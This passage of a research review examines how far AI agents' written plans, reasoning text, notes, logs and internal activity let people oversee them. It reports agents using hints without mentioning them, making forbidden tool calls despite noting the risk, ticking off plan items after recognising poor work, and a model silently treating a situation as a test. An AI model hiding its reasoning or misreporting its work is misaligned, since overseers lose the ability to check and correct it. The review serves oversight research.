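The grade is calculated from the checklist, and the larger models usually updated the grade when a checklist entry changed. With program traces, the largest model's answers matched the trace most often before it was edited, but changed least often after the edit. The model could probably work out the result from the program, so it didn't need the trace. As models get stronger, their answers can agree more often with what they have written while depending on it less.

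Across the 12 models tested, edits to the trace that introduced an error generally changed the answer more reliably than edits that corrected one. So although a model that ignores a corrupted trace and calculates the right result may be doing what the user wants, good judgement about errors explains at most part of why models ignore edits. The corrections were a harder test, though, because they were all in cases where the model had first made a mistake. The models also gave single answers with reasoning mode off, so the results may not carry over to agents that reason before each step.

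Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, found a much tighter link in agents that needed their reasoning. Two small Qwen models had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. The scaffold occasionally reported that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file were on a locked one, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% with reasoning.

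Replacing the reasoning with dots of the same length did not produce this benefit, and neither did an accurate table of the locks. When the agent's reasoning was replaced with reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the agent acted on the new text, even though its own history contradicted it.

The two studies are consistent with each other if text controls an action mainly when the model needs the text to work out what to do. In that case, as agents become capable enough not to need a written plan, the plan would also have less influence on what they do. This is an inference from small agents and single answers, and nobody has yet shown it for a leading model on a long task.

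A plan's influence can also fade within a run. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, asked Llama-3.1-70B to list its steps near the start of household tasks in ALFWorld. They then replayed each run without the plan and measured how much the model's internal activity before each action differed from the original run. The average difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, on a measure where 0 means no difference.

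The replay kept the agent's later thoughts, which may repeat parts of the plan, so the drop does not show that the model had forgotten it. In Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, the difference instead grew to about 0.13 over the run.

Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when a scaffold does shorten the history. Llama succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history and 22.0% when it kept only its basic instructions and the four latest messages. Keeping the plan as well did not help (20.7%), because the plan did not replace the lost record of what the agent had seen and done.

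### What follows when removing a plan changes nothing

If an agent succeeds equally often without a plan, it did not need the plan for those tasks, but the plan may still have changed what the agent did. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the to-do list did not help the 550B model fix more bugs, but it led the model to run many fewer checks after edits. A supervisor might care about those checks even when the final tests pass.

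The written plan may also have accurately described what the agent was going to do. If the agent works out the same steps without writing them down, it performs just as well when the plan is removed, but its supervisor can no longer see those steps in advance.

A plan may also raise an agent's success rate without being what the agent acts on. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study of models that drive cars, separates the question of whether written reasoning improves performance from whether it reflects the process that produces the action. In Somov and colleagues' results, for example, writing a formal query before answering questions about tables raised average accuracy from 41% to 49%, but the answer matched the query both before and after an edit in only about 22% of cases.

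Experiments that remove planning and compare success rates provide little evidence about oversight. To test oversight directly, researchers could plant mistakes in some runs and count how many a reviewer catches with the agent's plan, without it, and with a plausible but false plan. If reviewers catch fewer mistakes with the false plan than with none, then trusting plans can make reviewers miss mistakes, an effect that success rates would not show.

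### Reasoning text

Once a scaffold stops storing a plan, the closest substitute is the text a model writes while reasoning. Korbak and others argued in 2025 that this text is a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. On hard tasks, models have to work through intermediate steps in words, which people or software can read. Changes in training could take this opportunity away. For example, if developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it then does.

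If the argument is right, reasoning text should be most informative when the model cannot manage without it, as in Mouseli and Moayedi's file task. It should be less informative about influences the model doesn't have to work through. Chen and others, cited in *Mind the GAP* (2026), found that when models used a hint, they mentioned it in their reasoning in fewer than 20% of cases. Following a hint takes little thought, so the model can use it without mentioning it.

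*Mind the GAP* also looks for a more useful kind of mismatch, in which an agent mentions a risk in its reasoning but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. Software that reads the reasoning could still stop the call, even though the reasoning does not predict it.

The newest models seem to need written reasoning less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If both trends continue, people will have fewer stored plans and less written reasoning to inspect, because the same skill lets a model work without a stored plan and do more of its thinking silently.

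Some of the reasoning that models write never reaches users. DeepSeek's reasoning model returns its reasoning in a separate field, where a developer can save it. OpenAI has shown users summaries instead of the raw text since it released its first reasoning model in 2024. Its 2025 compaction service for developers returned an agent's shortened history encrypted, so the agent could continue from it but a person could not read it. A scaffold can avoid this by asking the model for an ordinary written summary, as Fan and colleagues' does. Product decisions therefore partly determine how much outsiders can read.

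### Memory files and action logs

People can still read notes and memory files however capable the model is, but these records go out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi tested cases in which a note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, but a later event locked it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases when it had access to its notes and in 10 when it didn't. With both notes and reasoning, it moved the file in 21.

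A supervisor can find places where an agent is likely to go wrong by comparing its notes with the current state of the files, since the agent may act on notes that are out of date. This works less well for an agent that reasons afresh at each step, because it relies less on its notes.

The scaffold writes the action log, so the log doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. It shows which files the agent opened and which commands it ran, but not why. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) studies agents that have to investigate before taking an action with consequences. When the researchers withheld the decisive evidence, agents sometimes acted anyway. An agent that looks up a record and then approves a payment appears careful in the log, even if it would have approved the payment whatever the record contained. The paper limits its findings to the support an observer can see and leaves open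 what the agent relied on.

Logs can also be too long to read, as with the six billion tokens from the first Fermat project. A ten-line plan is far easier to check, so people may be tempted to read only the plan and have software check the log.

### Reading internal activity

Researchers have found plans inside a model on a small scale. In 2025 Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Activity linked to the word "rabbit" appeared before the model began the second line, which ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they added activity linked to "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word.

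Somov and colleagues applied the same kind of test to written structures, but here the edits changed the result. However, the plan covered only one line of verse, while a coding agent may work for hours.

More recent methods turn a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the original model into a description in words. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards closer reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

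Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers backed up these findings with other methods, which was necessary because the method's training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand.

Anthropic also describes a "workspace" inside Claude that holds thoughts missing from the output. The researchers read it with a tool that translates activity in the middle of the network into the words it represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) report an improved version of the tool that more reliably finds the intermediate ideas a model uses while reasoning, though they present it as early work.

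Lindsey now considers translating activity into text a practical approach. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

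Accurately reading what a model represents may not reveal what it will do. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used a simple grid world with a key and a door. Before the model reasoned, the researchers could read from its internal activity with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open. But their estimate of its preferences, also based on its internal activity, predicted only 29% of its actions before reasoning and 45% after. Mouseli and Moayedi likewise found that an agent with an accurate account of the locks could still act unsafely when it did not reason.

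A model may also not hold a complete plan internally at any one moment. In a long job, it may work out its next few steps from the files and notes each time. A tool that reads the model's internal activity at one moment would then show only those steps, and a supervisor would still need the files and notes to see the rest of the plan.

### A lost check or a false comfort

Dropping written plans removes a check if someone reviews them. In Codex's Plan mode, for example, a user can read the plan and catch a misunderstood request. A plan can also reveal that steps that look harmless individually are harmful together. Without a plan, a scaffold can still hold a risky command for approval, but whoever approves it sees only that step.

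A written plan gives mostly false comfort if nobody compares it with what the agent does. An agent can tick off items even after recognising that the work is poor, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in METR's run. An automatic alarm for every departure from the plan wouldn't solve this. At the rates reported in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, it would go off in 32% to 88% of runs, and some departures are sensible responses to what the agent finds. For a strong agent, losing a plan that nothing enforces probably matters less than losing readable reasoning or a complete action log.

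Developers can also force the agent to follow the plan. In another condition of the same experiments, the scaffold gave the agent one step at a time, in the planned order. With plans that divided a task into subtasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 44% of SWE-bench Verified this way, compared with 36% when the plan was only text in its context. Somov and colleagues similarly found that most of the gap between text and answer disappeared when a tool calculated the answer from the structure.

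Enforcing a plan has drawbacks. On household tasks, agents completed only 30% to 41% of the divided plans before they ran out of budget. A fixed order also shows what the agent will do next but not why it chose those steps, and it brings back the rigid sequences that developers have been removing because they can limit strong models.
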